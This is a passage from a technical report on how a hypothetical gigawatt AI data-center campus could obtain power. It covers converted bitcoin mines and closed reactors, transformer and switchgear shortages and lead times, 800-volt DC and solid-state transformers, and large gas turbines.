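A data center can also share the grid connection of a power plant that is still operating. Many gas plants run only when demand is high, so their connections carry little power for most of the year. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Lovins, 2025) recommends building data centers and clean energy beside these underused plants, an arrangement it calls "Power Couples." New solar or wind farms and batteries supply the data center, and the gas plant fills in when they fall short. Any surplus goes to the grid through the existing connection. Because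 the site needs little power from the grid, the utility has fewer upgrades to make.

The problem comes on hot evenings after sunset, when the grid and the data center both need the gas plant's full output. The campus then needs enough batteries to last through the peak, or it has to use less power. The plant would also run more hours than before, which its air permit may not allow. Solar farms and batteries for a full gigawatt require a lot of land and their own construction project, so this method is probably faster for a 100 MW data center than for the example campus.

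### Closed reactors

Restarting a closed reactor returns firm power to the grid, although a data center that buys the power usually still needs its own grid connection. Palisades, an 805 MW reactor in Michigan, closed in May 2022. Holtec took it over to dismantle it, then decided to restart it. The federal government offered up to $1.52 billion in loan guarantees, and Michigan gave $150 million (Dwyer, 2025).

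Holtec planned to restart Palisades by the end of 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2025), then moved the date to early 2026 and later to possibly late March. A 2024 inspection had found cracks in thousands of steam generator tubes, and Holtec chose to reinforce the tubes with sleeves. By July 2026 it had finished the last major projects but had not announced a firm restart date, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Palisades* (2026). In September a fuel assembly tilted during loading, and workers needed a purpose-built machine to retrieve it.

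The Palisades nuclear plant was in cold shutdown on November 30, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). In this state, the reactor is fueled and its lid is closed, but its cooling water is below 93°C and at normal air pressure. Holtec still has to test the safety systems, heat and pressurize the water, start the chain reaction and connect the generator to complete the restart, which is already nearly a year late.

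The Crane Clean Energy Center in Pennsylvania, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, closed in 2019. Its owner, Constellation, is spending $1.6 billion to restart the 835 MW reactor and will sell the power to Microsoft for 20 years. Constellation first planned to restart it in 2028, according to Power Magazine's *Constellation Races to Revive Crane Nuclear Plant Amid Tight Timelines, Market Shifts*, and now aims for 2027. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished its environmental review in September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026).

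Crane also shows that connection rights can be worth moving from one plant to another. PJM had found that the grid upgrades needed to deliver all of Crane's power might take until after 2030, so Constellation asked to transfer 760 MW of rights from its Eddystone plant near Philadelphia. World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reported that FERC allowed this in June 2026. Two Eddystone units can keep running, but they give up the right to sell capacity, which is a promise to be available when PJM needs them. The transfer may matter more for Crane's income than for its opening date. American Nuclear Society's *FERC decision on Crane restart coming in June or July* reported that Constellation's chief executive said the plant would start before 2031 anyway and the issue was getting full credit for its capacity.

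### How much power these sites can supply

The Department of Energy estimated that cryptocurrency mining used 0.6–2.3% of US electricity in 2024, as Lovins notes. US consumers drew about 470 GW on average that year, so miners drew roughly 3–11 GW. Some mining sites are too small or remote for AI, and some have already changed hands. If half of this capacity is suitable, these sites could supply 1.5–5.5 GW.

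| Kind of site | Rough US total | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mines | 1.5–5.5 GW | Half of the power used by mining |
| Closed smelters | 1–2 GW | A few sites of up to about 500 MW |
| Old power plants | 2–5 GW | A guess, based on few projects |
| Closed reactors | 2.2 GW | Palisades, Crane and Duane Arnold in Iowa |

The total is about 7–15 GW, which is consistent with company figures. TeraWulf counts 2.8 GW at five sites, including Hawesville and Morgantown, according to TheEnergyMag's *Terawulf Adds 1.5 GW to AI Power Portfolio* (2026). Galaxy has approval for 1.63 GW at Helios, and Core Scientific (2026) has leased about 1.1 GW to customers. Together these come to about 5.5 GW, though some of that is expansion beyond the original connections.

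On the slower trend, AI data centers worldwide may add 55 GW in 2027, so even 15 GW would cover only about 14 weeks of that growth. Each sale also leaves fewer sites to take over. Few smelters are left to close, and E&E News' *Michigan nuclear plant operator delays restart* describes the three reactors as the only near-term way to get more power from old nuclear plants.

Expanding a converted site means asking the utility for more power. ERCOT approved another 830 MW at Helios in January 2026 after a new interconnection study (Harper 2026, *ERCOT approves 830 MW expansion at Galaxy’s Helios site*). At its site in Pecos, Texas, Core Scientific plans to generate some of the extra power itself (TheEnergyMag, *Core Scientific to Expand Pecos Campus Capacity to 1.5 GW*).

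### When the example campus would get power

A company that starts looking in December 2026 could probably buy a working bitcoin mine of 100 MW or more by mid-2027. Power would be available as soon as the miner switched off its machines. If the conversion went at the pace of Helios and Denton, the first 100 MW of AI chips would be running in mid- to late 2028. A builder as fast as SpaceXAI might do this by early 2028.

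Getting the full gigawatt is harder because few sites for sale have that much approved power. The company would probably have to buy two to five smaller sites and link them with optical fiber, or buy one large site and expand it.

| Stage | First 100 MW | Full gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Power available | Mid-2027 (range spring 2027 to early 2028) | Late 2028 (range early 2028 to 2031) |
| AI chips running | Mid-2028 (range early to late 2028) | Early 2030 (range 2029–2031) |

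These dates assume that the company finds willing sellers, and it will be bidding against other AI companies for the same sites. Retired plants would usually take longer than mines because they need the new study and may need new generation. Palisades and Crane could add to the grid's supply by 2027, but neither would give the campus a connection.

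## Buying transformers and switchgear

A bitcoin mine or an old smelter usually comes with its own substation. At any other site, the company behind the example campus has to buy transformers and switchgear or wait for the utility to buy them. The biggest units now take two to four years to arrive, which is longer than the fastest builders take to build a gigawatt campus.

### How a transformer works

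Inside a power transformer, two coils of wire surround the same steel core. Alternating current in the first coil magnetizes the core in one direction and then the other, and the changing magnetism creates a voltage in the second coil. The ratio of the two voltages equals the ratio of the numbers of turns, so with 1,000 turns on the first coil and 100 on the second, 345,000 volts becomes 34,500. The grid's voltage drifts during the day, so large units have a tap changer, which adjusts the number of turns while the transformer is running (AVEVA, *How to build a power transformer*).

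Makers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), based on voltage times current. A data center gets about 0.95 MW of useful power from each MVA, so the example campus needs roughly 1,050 MVA.

### How factories make one

A transformer's core is a stack of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, which contains about 3% silicon. The steel mill rolls and heats the metal so that its crystals line up, which makes it easy to magnetize along the length of the sheet. An insulating coating on each sheet stops stray currents from circulating through the core and wasting energy. Machines now do much of the cutting and stacking. Virginia Transformer, a US manufacturer, has one that stacks the sheets as it cuts them.

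The coils are harder to automate because nearly every order is different. Pereira (2026), in slides for the US Department of Energy, gives an average of about 1.3 large transformers built per design. Skilled workers wind the insulated copper by hand, and they have to be precise because a short circuit on the grid can push the coils apart with enormous force.

Workers then fit the coils onto the core, with paper and pressboard as insulation. These materials hold 8–10% of their weight in water, according to Virginia Transformer, and the water would weaken the insulation. The assembly therefore goes into a vacuum chamber, where hot solvent vapor heats it while pumps draw off the moisture. Next it goes into a steel tank full of oil, which insulates the coils and carries away their heat. The high-voltage conductors enter the tank through long hollow insulators called bushings.

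Finally, engineers measure the transformer's losses, run it until it reaches its working temperature and apply voltages far above normal. The largest units need a very large test bay, such as the one described in Virginia Transformer's *Testing*, which can handle 765,000 volts and 1,400 MVA. If each large unit occupied such a bay for a week, a factory with one bay could ship only about 50 a year, however many winders it hired. Winding is probably the step that most limits output in most factories, but a maker that hires more winders will soon need more drying chambers and test bays.

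### Breakers and switchgear

When a circuit breaker opens, current keeps flowing for a moment through an arc of hot gas between its contacts. Alternating current on the US grid falls to zero 120 times a second. A high-voltage breaker blows insulating gas across the arc so that the arc can't restart after the current reaches zero. Medium-voltage breakers usually open in a vacuum, where there is little material to sustain an arc. Factories assemble breakers, switches and sensors in metal cabinets to make switchgear.

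Manufacturers reuse the same designs for most breakers and switchgear, so they should be able to raise output faster than transformer makers. But many high-voltage breakers need bushings, as transformers do, so a bushing shortage can delay both.

### What the example campus needs

| Equipment | Rough number for 1 GW | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Main power transformers | 5 of 300 MVA, or 9 of 160 MVA | 1,050 MVA plus one or two spares |
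| High-voltage breakers | 11–18 | Three for every two lines or transformers |
| Padmount transformers | 420–600 | 2.5 MVA each, with some spares |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | 210–300 sets | One for every two padmounts |

Padmounts are the cabinet-sized transformers beside each building. The ratio of switchgear to padmounts comes from a 2026 forecast by the research firm Wood Mackenzie, which the American Public Power Association summarized. The firm counted 1,573 padmounts for the largest US cloud companies in 2025 and expects 9,395 in 2030. The example campus alone would need more than a quarter of the 2025 number.

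The first 100 MW needs only one 160 MVA transformer, or two for reliability, and about 50 padmounts.

### Are the waits getting shorter?

Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* put the average wait for a transformer at about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. The newer figures in Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) show waits starting to fall, at least for large units:

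| Equipment | Early 2025 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers that connect generators | 148 weeks | 143 weeks |
| Other power transformers | 138 weeks | 128 weeks |
| Switchgear | 47 weeks | 44 weeks |
| Three-phase padmounts | 30 weeks | 46 weeks |

Evidence of further progress in 2026 is hard to find, partly because many articles still quote the mid-2025 survey as if it were current. Hitachi Energy, the world's largest transformer maker, had waits of up to 40 months for large units in January, according to S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026). Wood Mackenzie's 2026 forecast gives waits of 18–36 months for critical components. In May, Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) gave waits of more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest.

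In November, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell 2026) reported waits of more than two years, four times those of early 2022, based on a Johns Hopkins University study. That study, *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin 2026), repeats an earlier source's figure of "up to 2 years". Waits have probably leveled off at around two to two and a half years for a typical large unit and three to four for the most specialized ones.

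Recent figures for delivery times of high-voltage breakers are scarce. Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid* reports a wait of about 151 weeks in late 2023, roughly double the wait before the pandemic. A buyer who has secured transformers should check that the breakers won't arrive after them.

### How large is the shortage?

Wood Mackenzie estimated in August 2025 that US supply of power transformers would fall 30% short of demand that year, according to POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. In September it put demand at 39% above supply, which is equivalent to a 28% shortfall. Demand for generator transformers was twice the supply, largely because every new solar or wind farm needs at least one. *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* (Behr 2025) reported that imports were expected to provide 80% of the large transformers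 sold in the United States in 2025 and half of the small ones.

Forecasts for 2030 differ. Wood Mackenzie expects the shortage of power transformers to shrink from about 7,400 units in 2025 to 1,100 in 2030, as new factories open and developers build fewer solar and wind farms. Yao and Dvorkin expect large transformers to become scarcer. They estimated the equipment the United States will need each year, converted it into tons of metal, and compared this with what manufacturers could get if their share of US metal supplies stayed near its historical level. They project that if electricity demand grows quickly, the country will be 14.5% short of transformers in 2030, with copper the first metal to run out.

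This is probably too pessimistic about copper. Yao and Dvorkin estimate that 1,000 MVA of ordinary transformers contain about 66 tons of copper, which costs around a million dollars, so transformer makers could easily outbid other users for it. The special copper wire for the coils may be a more serious limit, since Wood Mackenzie reports that it is in short supply.

Both forecasts predict serious shortages of the smaller transformers that data centers use. Wood Mackenzie expects the shortage of three-phase padmounts to grow from about 27,500 units in 2025 to 43,700 in 2030. Yao and Dvorkin find that even with moderate growth in demand, makers could supply only about half of the data center transformers needed in 2027, though their model allocates scarce metal to the grid's transformers first. Padmounts could therefore be the bottleneck for a campus, unless direct current or solid-state transformers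 reduce the number it needs.

### Prices

Power transformers cost 77% more in 2025 than in 2019, according to POWER Magazine. Metal prices explain only part of this. Schwartz found in *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* that makers' margins on power transformers had grown fourfold since 2020, to around 20% of the price. A Wood Mackenzie analyst told the American Public Power Association that some makers have demanded that customers with year-old orders pay 20% more to keep their delivery dates.

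AI companies can afford these prices. Wood Mackenzie puts a US-built 20 MVA transformer at $1.28 million before tariffs, or $64,000 per MVA. Nine 160 MVA units would cost $92 million at that rate, but the actual cost is probably much lower because large transformers are cheaper per MVA. Paying double would cost no more than leaving the campus's AI hardware idle for a week.

Yury Dvorkin told Trapnell that utilities have to outbid data center developers for the same equipment, and that the extra cost ends up on household bills.

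### New factories

| Factory | Investment | Products | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Energy, Charlotte, North Carolina | $421 million | Large power transformers | Early 2027 |
| Eaton, South Carolina | $340 million | Three-phase transformers | 2027 |
| Hitachi Energy, South Boston, Virginia | $457 million | Large power transformers | 2028 |
| Hitachi Energy, Gallman, Mississippi | $528 million | 10–160 MVA units | 2029 |

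Most of these figures come from POWER Magazine. Charlotte's budget was originally $150 million, and the newer figure comes from pv magazine. *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026) gives the details for Gallman. Gallman will double Hitachi's US output of small and medium power transformers, according to *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers* (Walton, 2026).

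Expanding an existing factory can be much cheaper than building a new one. Virginia Transformer is spending $40 million to raise output at its Georgia plant by 70%, and HD Hyundai planned to raise its US production by 30% by 2026. Siemens Energy intends to expand its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030 (Penrod 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*).

Makers rarely announce how many MVA a new factory will produce, but its cost allows a rough estimate. The two Hitachi plants and the Siemens plant cost $1.4 billion together. If they ship transformers worth about that much each year, at $20,000–40,000 per MVA, they would add 35–70 GVA a year (1 GVA is 1,000 MVA).

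Each gigawatt of new demand needs perhaps 3–4 GVA of large transformers across the power plant, the grid and the campus. The three factories could therefore support roughly 10–20 GW of new data centers a year by about 2030, if no one else bought their output. Other customers will buy much of it, some of them only to replace old units.

Rystad Energy gives a much higher total. It expected nearly 200 GVA of new manufacturing capacity to open in 2026, with the United States in the lead. At 3–4 GVA per gigawatt, that would support 50–65 GW a year once the factories reach full output, about as much as AI may add worldwide in 2027 on the slower trend.

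### Why makers hesitate

Transformer makers cut capacity during an earlier slump in demand, when customers could get a transformer within months. A new factory takes two to three years to open and then needs decades of orders. "Nobody wants to overinvest," Hitachi Energy's chief executive, Andreas Schierenbeck, told McDonnell (*Electric grid transformer delays show no sign of easing*, 2026). Hitachi adds capacity only after customers commit to buying the output. A Wood Mackenzie analyst told Channel Dive that some makers also worry that the data center boom is a short-lived bubble.

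Manufacturers' caution is reasonable, but it means they expand in response to signed contracts rather than forecasts. AI companies could speed up expansion by committing to buy several years of output, as the German utility E.ON did in a $700 million deal with Hitachi.

Money alone won't open a factory quickly. Some of the specialized machinery takes two to four years to procure, according to Megaproject, and makers also need more trained winders. Then there are the materials and parts:

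- **Electrical steel.** Cleveland-Cliffs is the only North American producer of the grain-oriented kind for transformers. US tariffs make imported steel expensive, so many makers import finished cores from Mexico and Canada.
- **Bushings.** Patel (2026), in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*, reported waits of two years. Trench Group has opened a $60 million bushing factory in Charlotte and planned its first deliveries for the end of 2026.
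- **Pressboard.** Hitachi is spending more than $330 million on an insulation factory in Ontario, due by 2028, according to Evertiq's *Hitachi Energy invests over $330M in transformer insulation factory in Ontario* (2026).

A transformer maker that doubles its floor space may therefore still have to wait for its own suppliers to expand.

### Ways round the queue

Standard designs save the manufacturer engineering time and let it order parts early. They also let the customer move a spare from one site to another. Schierenbeck told McDonnell that technology companies are increasingly willing to accept standard equipment, but the local utility may own the substation and insist on its own specifications. A standard unit also still needs time in the drying chamber and the test bay.

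A slot reservation is a paid place in a manufacturer's production schedule that isn't yet a firm order. pv magazine reported that some developers buy slots at a premium before they have chosen a site. They risk losing their money or ending up with a transformer of the wrong voltage, but the possible loss is small for an AI company. A company that first contacts manufacturers in December 2026 will find many of the early slots taken.

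**Refurbished and canceled units.** A used transformer of the right size and voltage could power the first 100 MW. But few large ones are for sale, and their old insulation makes them more likely to fail. Finding enough matching units for the full gigawatt would be much harder.

**Smaller makers.** Patrick Tarver, a broker, told POWER Magazine that there is no shortage and that he can deliver a substation transformer 12–14 months after the buyer approves the drawings. He blames utilities for buying only from familiar suppliers. Tarver profits from such sales, but Rystad puts the wait for most units at more than 12 months, which makes his claim plausible for ordinary sizes. The buyer has to check the quality of an unfamiliar factory, and the utility may refuse to approve it.

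**Imports from South Korea.** US tariffs change often, but at late-2025 rates an importer paid 50% on the value of the steel and aluminum in a South Korean transformer and 15% on the rest. If these metals made up 30% of the value, the total tariff would be about 26%, or $24 million on $92 million of transformers. That is less than the cost of two days' delay. Transport is a bigger problem because the largest units weigh about 400 tons and the US has few railcars that can carry them, which can add months to a project, according to the Cobb County Courier.

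Chinese factories could add a lot to the supply of transformers and switchgear, but federal rules limit Chinese content in energy projects that claim certain tax credits. These limits affect solar farms and batteries more than a data center's own substation. Utilities may still reject Chinese transformers because of cybersecurity or domestic-content requirements, so an AI company would find them easiest to use on an off-grid campus.

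### When the equipment would arrive

If the company places an ordinary order in January 2027 and waits 128 weeks, its main transformers will arrive in mid-2029. Installation and testing on site take perhaps another three months. The company could get transformers sooner by buying standard units from several makers, including foreign ones, and paying extra for early production slots.

| Way of buying | Equipment ready for first 100 MW | Ready for full gigawatt |
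|---|---|---|
| Ordinary order from a large maker | Late 2029 (range late 2028 to 2030) | Early 2030 (range 2029–2031) |
| Standard units from several makers | Late 2028 (range spring 2028 to early 2029) | Early 2029 (range late 2028 to 2030) |

The earlier delivery dates are soon enough for a flexible grid connection, but only if the company orders before the utility finishes its study. If it orders only after signing an ordinary connection agreement in early 2029, the transformers may not arrive until mid-2031.

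## Redesigning the data center's wiring to need less equipment

The example campus needs 420–600 padmount transformers partly because data centers distribute power inside their buildings as alternating current (AC), which chips can't use. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and more than 80 equipment makers are developing an alternative that distributes direct current (DC) at 800 volts. It would eliminate the need for some scarce equipment, but not for the large transformers with the longest waits.

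### The usual chain

Power often crosses a large campus at 34,500 volts. Lee, Wojda and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers*, describe how it then reaches the chips. There are usually six conversions:

1. A padmount transformer lowers the voltage to 480 volts.
2. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of converters connected to batteries, turns the alternating current into direct current.
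3. The UPS turns it back into alternating current. The computers always run on this output, so they keep working when the grid fails and the batteries take over.
4. Distribution units and overhead metal bars carry the power to the racks, where power supplies convert it to direct current at about 54 volts.
5. A converter on each circuit board lowers this to about 12 volts.
6. Small regulators beside the chip lower it to about 1 volt.

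The UPS loses 2–3% of the power, according to *Inside the 800VDC Revolution* (Bontigui, Eliahou Ontiveros and Wang, 2026). An ordinary transformer and a rectifier, which converts AC to DC, together lose about 4%, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). More than 6% of the power therefore turns into heat before the last two steps.

### Why 800 volts?

The main reason for the change is that racks are becoming more powerful. Chips in the same rack exchange data over short copper cables, much faster than chips in different racks can, so Nvidia packs more of them into each rack. Its Vera Rubin racks draw around 200 kW, and its planned Kyber racks would draw about 600 kW. A future rack might draw 1 MW:

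1,000,000 watts ÷ 54 volts ≈ 18,500 amperes

1,000,000 watts ÷ 800 volts = 1,250 amperes

At 800 volts, the current is about 15 times smaller. Losses depend on the square of the current, so the same conductor would give off about 220 times less heat. In practice, designers use much of this gain to make the conductors thinner.

Nvidia says a 1 MW rack running at 54 volts needs up to 200 kg of copper bars. A thousand such racks would need up to 200 tons, but that much copper costs only about $3 million. Space is the bigger problem, because the power supplies for one of these racks would fill an entire rack.

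In the 2026 Nvidia white paper *800 VDC Architecture*, Huntington and Tu describe three ways to supply 800 volts. They expect AC and DC designs to coexist, and AC remains the default.

| Design | Where AC becomes 800-volt DC | What it removes | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power rack | Beside the computing racks | Almost nothing | Second half of 2026 |
| Row power center | At the end of a row, up to 2 MW | Power racks and many AC cables | From about autumn 2027 |
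| DC power block | Outside the hall, about 4.8 MW | The usual UPS and much of the 480-volt equipment | Around 2029 |

The date for power blocks comes from a forecast by Bontigui and colleagues, who expect DC distribution across whole sites to become practical in 2029. They estimate that 800-volt designs will power about 39 GW of new capacity by 2030, at first entirely through power racks. Because these racks leave the transformers and UPS in place, the early growth of 800-volt power will do little to relieve the equipment shortage. The racks cost about $500,000 per megawatt, or $385 million for the example campus's 770 MW of IT power, equal to the cost of four weeks of idle hardware.

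The schedule has also slipped. In 2025, Nvidia expected full-scale production of 800-volt data centers in 2027. Huntington and Tu now expect the equipment that converts 34,500 volts directly to 800 volts DC to arrive toward 2029.

### Solid-state transformers

A DC power block can use an ordinary transformer to lower the voltage and a rectifier to turn the AC into DC. This is mature technology, but it still needs the ordinary transformer. A solid-state transformer does both jobs in one device. Semiconductor switches turn the incoming AC into DC, then into AC that alternates thousands of times a second. A small transformer lowers the voltage, and more switches turn the output into 800-volt DC.

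The transformer can be small because it runs at a high frequency. The voltage a coil can handle is proportional to the frequency, the number of turns and the cross-section of the core, so raising the frequency from 60 to 10,000 cycles a second would, in principle, cut the cross-section needed by more than 99%. Heat and insulation prevent designers from shrinking it that far. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which the complete device has a third of the weight and volume of conventional equipment. Energy Central notes that the device also avoids grain-oriented electrical steel.

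The semiconductors in a solid-state transformer limit its voltage. A demonstrator by the Swiss university EPFL and the chipmaker Navitas takes in 3,300 volts and delivers 250 kW (Electronic Design, *Novel Solid-State Transformer Supports 800-V DC Power in AI Data Centers*). To reach grid voltages, makers usually connect many modules in series. If each module handles 2,000 volts, a 13,800-volt supply needs six per phase and a 34,500-volt supply needs fifteen, allowing for the peaks of the AC wave. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) points out that each module may also need insulation that can withstand the full grid voltage. Most products on sale are for supplies of about 15,000 volts. A campus could distribute power at that voltage, but its cables would have to carry more than twice the current they would at 34,500 volts.

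Reliability is harder to judge because few units have run for long. The steel and copper in an ordinary transformer can survive a brief short circuit, but the semiconductors in a solid-state transformer can fail almost at once, so the device has to detect the fault and protect them. Makers also add spare modules so that the device can keep running when one fails. Enphase, a maker of solar equipment, advertises availability of up to 99.999%, or about five minutes of downtime a year, according to TaiyangNews' *Enphase Develops AI Data Center SST*. Enphase has not yet sold any of these units, so this figure is a design goal.

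Little price information is public. The California Energy Commission (2026) is giving about $8.5 million to a 2 MW pilot, but the money also pays for research and software.

### Pilots and orders

North Carolina State University, the New York Power Authority and the research institute EPRI tested a 1 MW unit in August 2026. It was about 98% efficient, compared with 96% for a conventional transformer and rectifier. T&D World reported that it was the first independently verified unit of its size to run on a live utility line.

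Commercial projects are still small. The startup Amperesand aimed to deploy 30 MW in 2026, according to Data Center Richness. The California pilot will install two units made by Alderbuck at the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC (2026)). Enphase plans to demonstrate its 1.25 MW unit by the end of 2026 and deliver in volume in 2028. Bayern Innovativ's *New Transformer for Data Centers* (2026) reports that Siemens and the transformer specialist Reinhausen announced in August that they would develop a unit for supplies of up to 36,000 volts.

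Heron Power has the largest plans. Canary Media reported in February 2026 that the startup would build a factory able to make 40 GW of equipment a year. Heron plans to start full production in the second half of 2027 and to have made hundreds of megawatts by the end of that year. It has lined up 50 GW of orders with prospective customers, but some of those orders may never become firm purchases. Solar farms and grid batteries will compete with data centers for its output.

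If Heron succeeds, it could expand supply faster than ordinary transformer makers can. Newsroom America puts the cost of Heron's California factory at $100 million, less than a quarter of what Hitachi is spending in Virginia. But such factories depend on outside chipmakers, and no company has yet made solid-state transformers at close to this scale.

### Batteries for backup

Operators can save equipment without changing the voltage by moving the backup batteries into the racks. Google and Meta did this years ago. According to Bontigui and colleagues, this design avoids the losses in a central UPS and halves the battery capacity needed, because the site no longer needs two UPS systems. They expect most other operators to keep the central UPS for now because it is easier to manage.

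Rack batteries don't replace diesel generators. The batteries in Nvidia's first power rack supply 80 kW for 60 seconds, long enough for a generator to start. The whole example campus uses about 17 MWh in one minute, 4,000 MWh in four hours and 48,000 MWh in two days. Large batteries could replace the diesel generators during short outages, if the company can get enough of them. In a longer outage, the campus would have to shut down most of its chips, but it could keep a few generators to power cooling, networks and data storage.

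### Smoothing sudden swings

The chips in a training run pause at the same time to exchange results, so the campus's power use can drop and recover every few seconds. These swings can disturb other equipment on the grid, especially if their frequency matches one at which the grid naturally oscillates.

Suppose the campus's draw falls by 300 MW for two seconds in each training step. A battery or capacitor would have to absorb 167 kWh to offset the drop. Two electric cars can store about that much but can't absorb it nearly fast enough, so smoothing requires high power rather than large capacity. Each 18.3 kW power supply in Nvidia's power rack stores 1,200 joules, enough for about a fifteenth of a second at full output, so larger units have to handle slower swings.

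The drop in power when a training run stops suddenly is harder to smooth out. Grid operators limit how fast power draw can change, from 10 MW per minute in Alberta to 60 MW per minute in Denmark, according to Song and colleagues. If 300 MW of computing stopped at once, the batteries would have to absorb 75 MWh under the Alberta limit, or 12.5 MWh under the Danish one. Software can reduce the energy they must absorb by slowing the chips down gradually.

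### Building with fewer spares

Traditional data centers often install two complete sets of power equipment so that either can carry the full load. Huntington and Tu describe arrangements that need less spare equipment. In today's AC racks, four power feeds share a load that three can carry. In the proposed power blocks, one spare backs up every four.

| Arrangement | Equipment needed for 770 MW of computing |
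|---|---|
| Two complete sets | 1,540 MW |
| Four units sharing the load of three | 1,030 MW |
| One spare for every four units | 960 MW |
| No spares | 770 MW |

Replacing two complete sets of power equipment with one set plus a spare for every four units cuts the equipment needed by more than a third, and an operator can do this with ordinary AC. AI training can tolerate more downtime than a bank's computers can, because a training run can restart from its last saved state. An hour of downtime at the example campus wastes about $600,000 of hardware time. Ten extra hours of downtime a year would cost about $6 million, less than half the cost of opening one day late.

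The company should still protect the cooling pumps, because chips can overheat quickly without them. It should also buy a spare main transformer, which costs perhaps $10 million. Without a spare, if one of seven 160 MVA units failed and the replacement took 128 weeks, the idle hardware would cost about $1.8 billion.

### Safety, standards and new shortages

Direct current is harder to interrupt than alternating current because it never falls to zero, so an arc can keep burning. A conventional breaker can take up to 20 milliseconds to stop a fault. Solid-state breakers take less than one millisecond, but they cost more and waste some power as heat. Nvidia's design cuts the power to a cable before anyone can unplug it. Converters can limit the current that feeds a fault, which could make a DC arc less violent than an AC one.

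The rules for this equipment are incomplete. Engineers have not settled how to ground an 800-volt system, and Huntington and Tu list four methods under evaluation. They want regulators to accept arc-hazard calculations that account for the converters' current limits. Local inspectors, who have to approve each building, also need training. Power racks can be certified under existing rules for computer equipment, which is one reason they are arriving first.

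The largest buyers also use different designs. Nvidia uses two conductors with 800 volts between them, while Google and Meta favor one conductor at +400 volts and another at −400, with a shared midpoint. Google chose 400 volts partly to use parts made for electric cars. This should help supply, but McKinsey warns that DC breakers, connectors and insulation could become bottlenecks.

### How much equipment this saves

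The 800-volt blocks would supply only the computing equipment. The example campus would need about 200 of these 4.8 MW blocks, including one spare for every four. Cooling and other loads would still need about a quarter of the usual number of padmount transformers.

| Equipment for 1 GW | Usual AC design | Blocks with ordinary transformers | Blocks with solid-state transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
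| Main power transformers | 5–9 | 5–9 | 5–9 |
| Smaller ordinary transformers | 420–600 | 300–340, mostly twice the size | 100–140 |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | 210–300 sets | 150–170 sets | 150–170 sets |

These rough estimates assume one set of switchgear for every two transformers or blocks. Solid-state transformers would save about 320–460 padmounts per gigawatt. If 10 GW of new US data centers used them in 2030, that would cut the padmount shortage Wood Mackenzie forecasts for that year by roughly a tenth.

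A redesigned data center still needs large grid transformers, because no solid-state product can replace them yet. One Texas data center has received four, each rated at 225 MVA and 138,000 volts, according to Transformer Technology's *PTT Delivers Transformer for Texas Data Center Project* (2026).

Higher efficiency helps a little. Nvidia puts the saving at up to 5%, which is close to what the loss figures above imply for a site that replaces both its UPS and its ordinary transformers. The example campus could run nearly 5% more chips on the same grid connection. Operators that have already removed the central UPS would gain only about 2%, and racks that still use 54 volts inside lose some of the saving in an extra conversion.

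An off-grid campus could avoid much more equipment. Many generators produce power at voltages that solid-state transformers can already accept, so it could do without large transformers. It would have to be split into many separate blocks, each with its own generators, because a single 13,800-volt system would need to carry about 42,000 amperes to deliver a gigawatt.

### When the example campus could use it

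| Equipment inside the campus | Ready for first 100 MW | Ready for full gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Usual AC design, with or without power racks | Early 2028 (range late 2027 to mid-2028) | Late 2028 (range mid-2028 to 2029) |
| Blocks with ordinary transformers | Late 2028 (range mid-2028 to 2029) | 2029 (range 2029–2030) |
| Blocks with solid-state transformers | Late 2028 (range early 2028 to 2029) | 2030 (range 2029–2031) |

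The dates for the 800-volt blocks are guesses that depend on certification and on factories that haven't opened yet. The safest plan is to build the first halls with AC and few spares, and leave room for power blocks in later halls. If the campus relies on the grid, its main transformers will probably arrive in late 2028 at the earliest, so changing the wiring inside the buildings won't help the campus open sooner.

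## Ordering large gas turbines

In the United States, new firm power usually comes from natural gas plants built around one or more heavy-duty gas turbines. GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan make most of the world's supply of these turbines. In July 2026, GE Vernova (2026) told investors that by the end of the year it would be mostly sold out through 2030.

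### How a gas turbine works

A compressor at the front of a gas turbine draws in air and squeezes it to about 20 times atmospheric pressure. Natural gas burns in the compressed air and heats it to around 1,600°C. The hot gas expands through rows of blades and turns a shaft, which drives the compressor and a generator.

In a simple-cycle plant, the exhaust leaves through a chimney at about 600°C, and the plant converts about 42% of the fuel's energy into electricity. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to boil water, and the steam drives a second turbine. This raises the efficiency to about 62% and increases the output by about half. One large US model produces roughly 380 MW alone and 570 MW with its steam turbine.

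The example campus could therefore run on three of these turbines in simple cycle, or two in combined cycle. A breakdown of one would cut the supply by a third or a half, so the company would want a grid connection as backup or at least one more turbine.

If gas costs $4 per million British thermal units, a year's fuel for the campus costs about $200 million in simple cycle and $135 million in combined cycle. The difference is less than the cost of one week of idle AI hardware. The steam equipment takes longer to build, so a company in a hurry would start in simple cycle and add the steam turbine later.

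Before the shortage, a customer could get a large turbine in about two years and prepare the site in the meantime. A simple-cycle plant could start operating about two and a half years after the order, and a combined-cycle plant after three to four. Site work still takes about as long, but the turbine now arrives much later.

### Why the hot section limits output

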